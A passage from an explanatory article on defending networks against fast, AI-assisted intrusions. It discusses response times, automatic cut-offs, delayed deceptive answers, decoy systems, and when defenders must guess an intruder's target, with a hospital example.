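where the clock starts at the first action that distinguishes one goal from another. Software can make the inference itself quickly, at least on small problems, so human review and an attacker who reveals its goal late are bigger obstacles.

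The attacks of 2026 leave little time for either. According to Roh and colleagues, criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and in some cases they gained privileged access within hours of first targeting an organisation. The campaign against print-management software showed that minutes can be enough. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", ITPro reports in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

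Automatic responses can be much faster than that. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, an attacker logged in to a decoy, and the service refused the attacker's next attempt to copy records within 303 milliseconds. Another user made 100 requests without trouble. This was a single measurement on a tiny system, but it suggests that a defence can cut off one attacker almost at once if an alert triggers the response directly.

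Suppose an attacker in the running example needs ten minutes to get from the gateway to its target, and probes the reporting tool after six. A security team that takes half an hour to respond can't use that clue. It must either have protection in place already or have the gateway cut automatically at the first sign of an intruder. An automatic system that responds in a second can wait for the probe and still have almost four minutes left. It could then protect the database and keep the gateway open, as long as the probe isn't a feint.

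A defender can also gain time to respond. Roh and colleagues' software delayed its deceptive answers by two to four seconds. A three-second delay would add 50 minutes to 1,000 requests sent one after another, but only five minutes if ten agents shared the work. Designing a network so that attackers reveal their goal earlier also helps, because the defender can start responding sooner.

### Where intent still matters

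A defender that plans its fixes in advance still has to list what attackers might want, because the analysis finds routes only to the targets it is given. It doesn't have to decide which target a particular intruder is after. To send attackers to a copy, the defender has to judge whether a visitor is hostile. That is simpler than working out the visitor's exact goal, but a wrong answer can still shut out a customer or let an exploit through.

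Knowing the attacker's goal matters more when measures that cover every plan are unavailable or too expensive. A hospital can't cut its outside connection at every alert, and an intruder already inside may have separate routes to patient records and medical equipment. If the hospital can isolate only the records or only the equipment without endangering patients, it has to estimate which the intruder wants. A partial decoy requires the same guess, since the simulated intruders in Shinde and colleagues' honeypot often left when they found the wrong kind of data. A full copy of the system avoids the guess, but a copy of a hospital network would be far harder to build and maintain than a copy of one web application.
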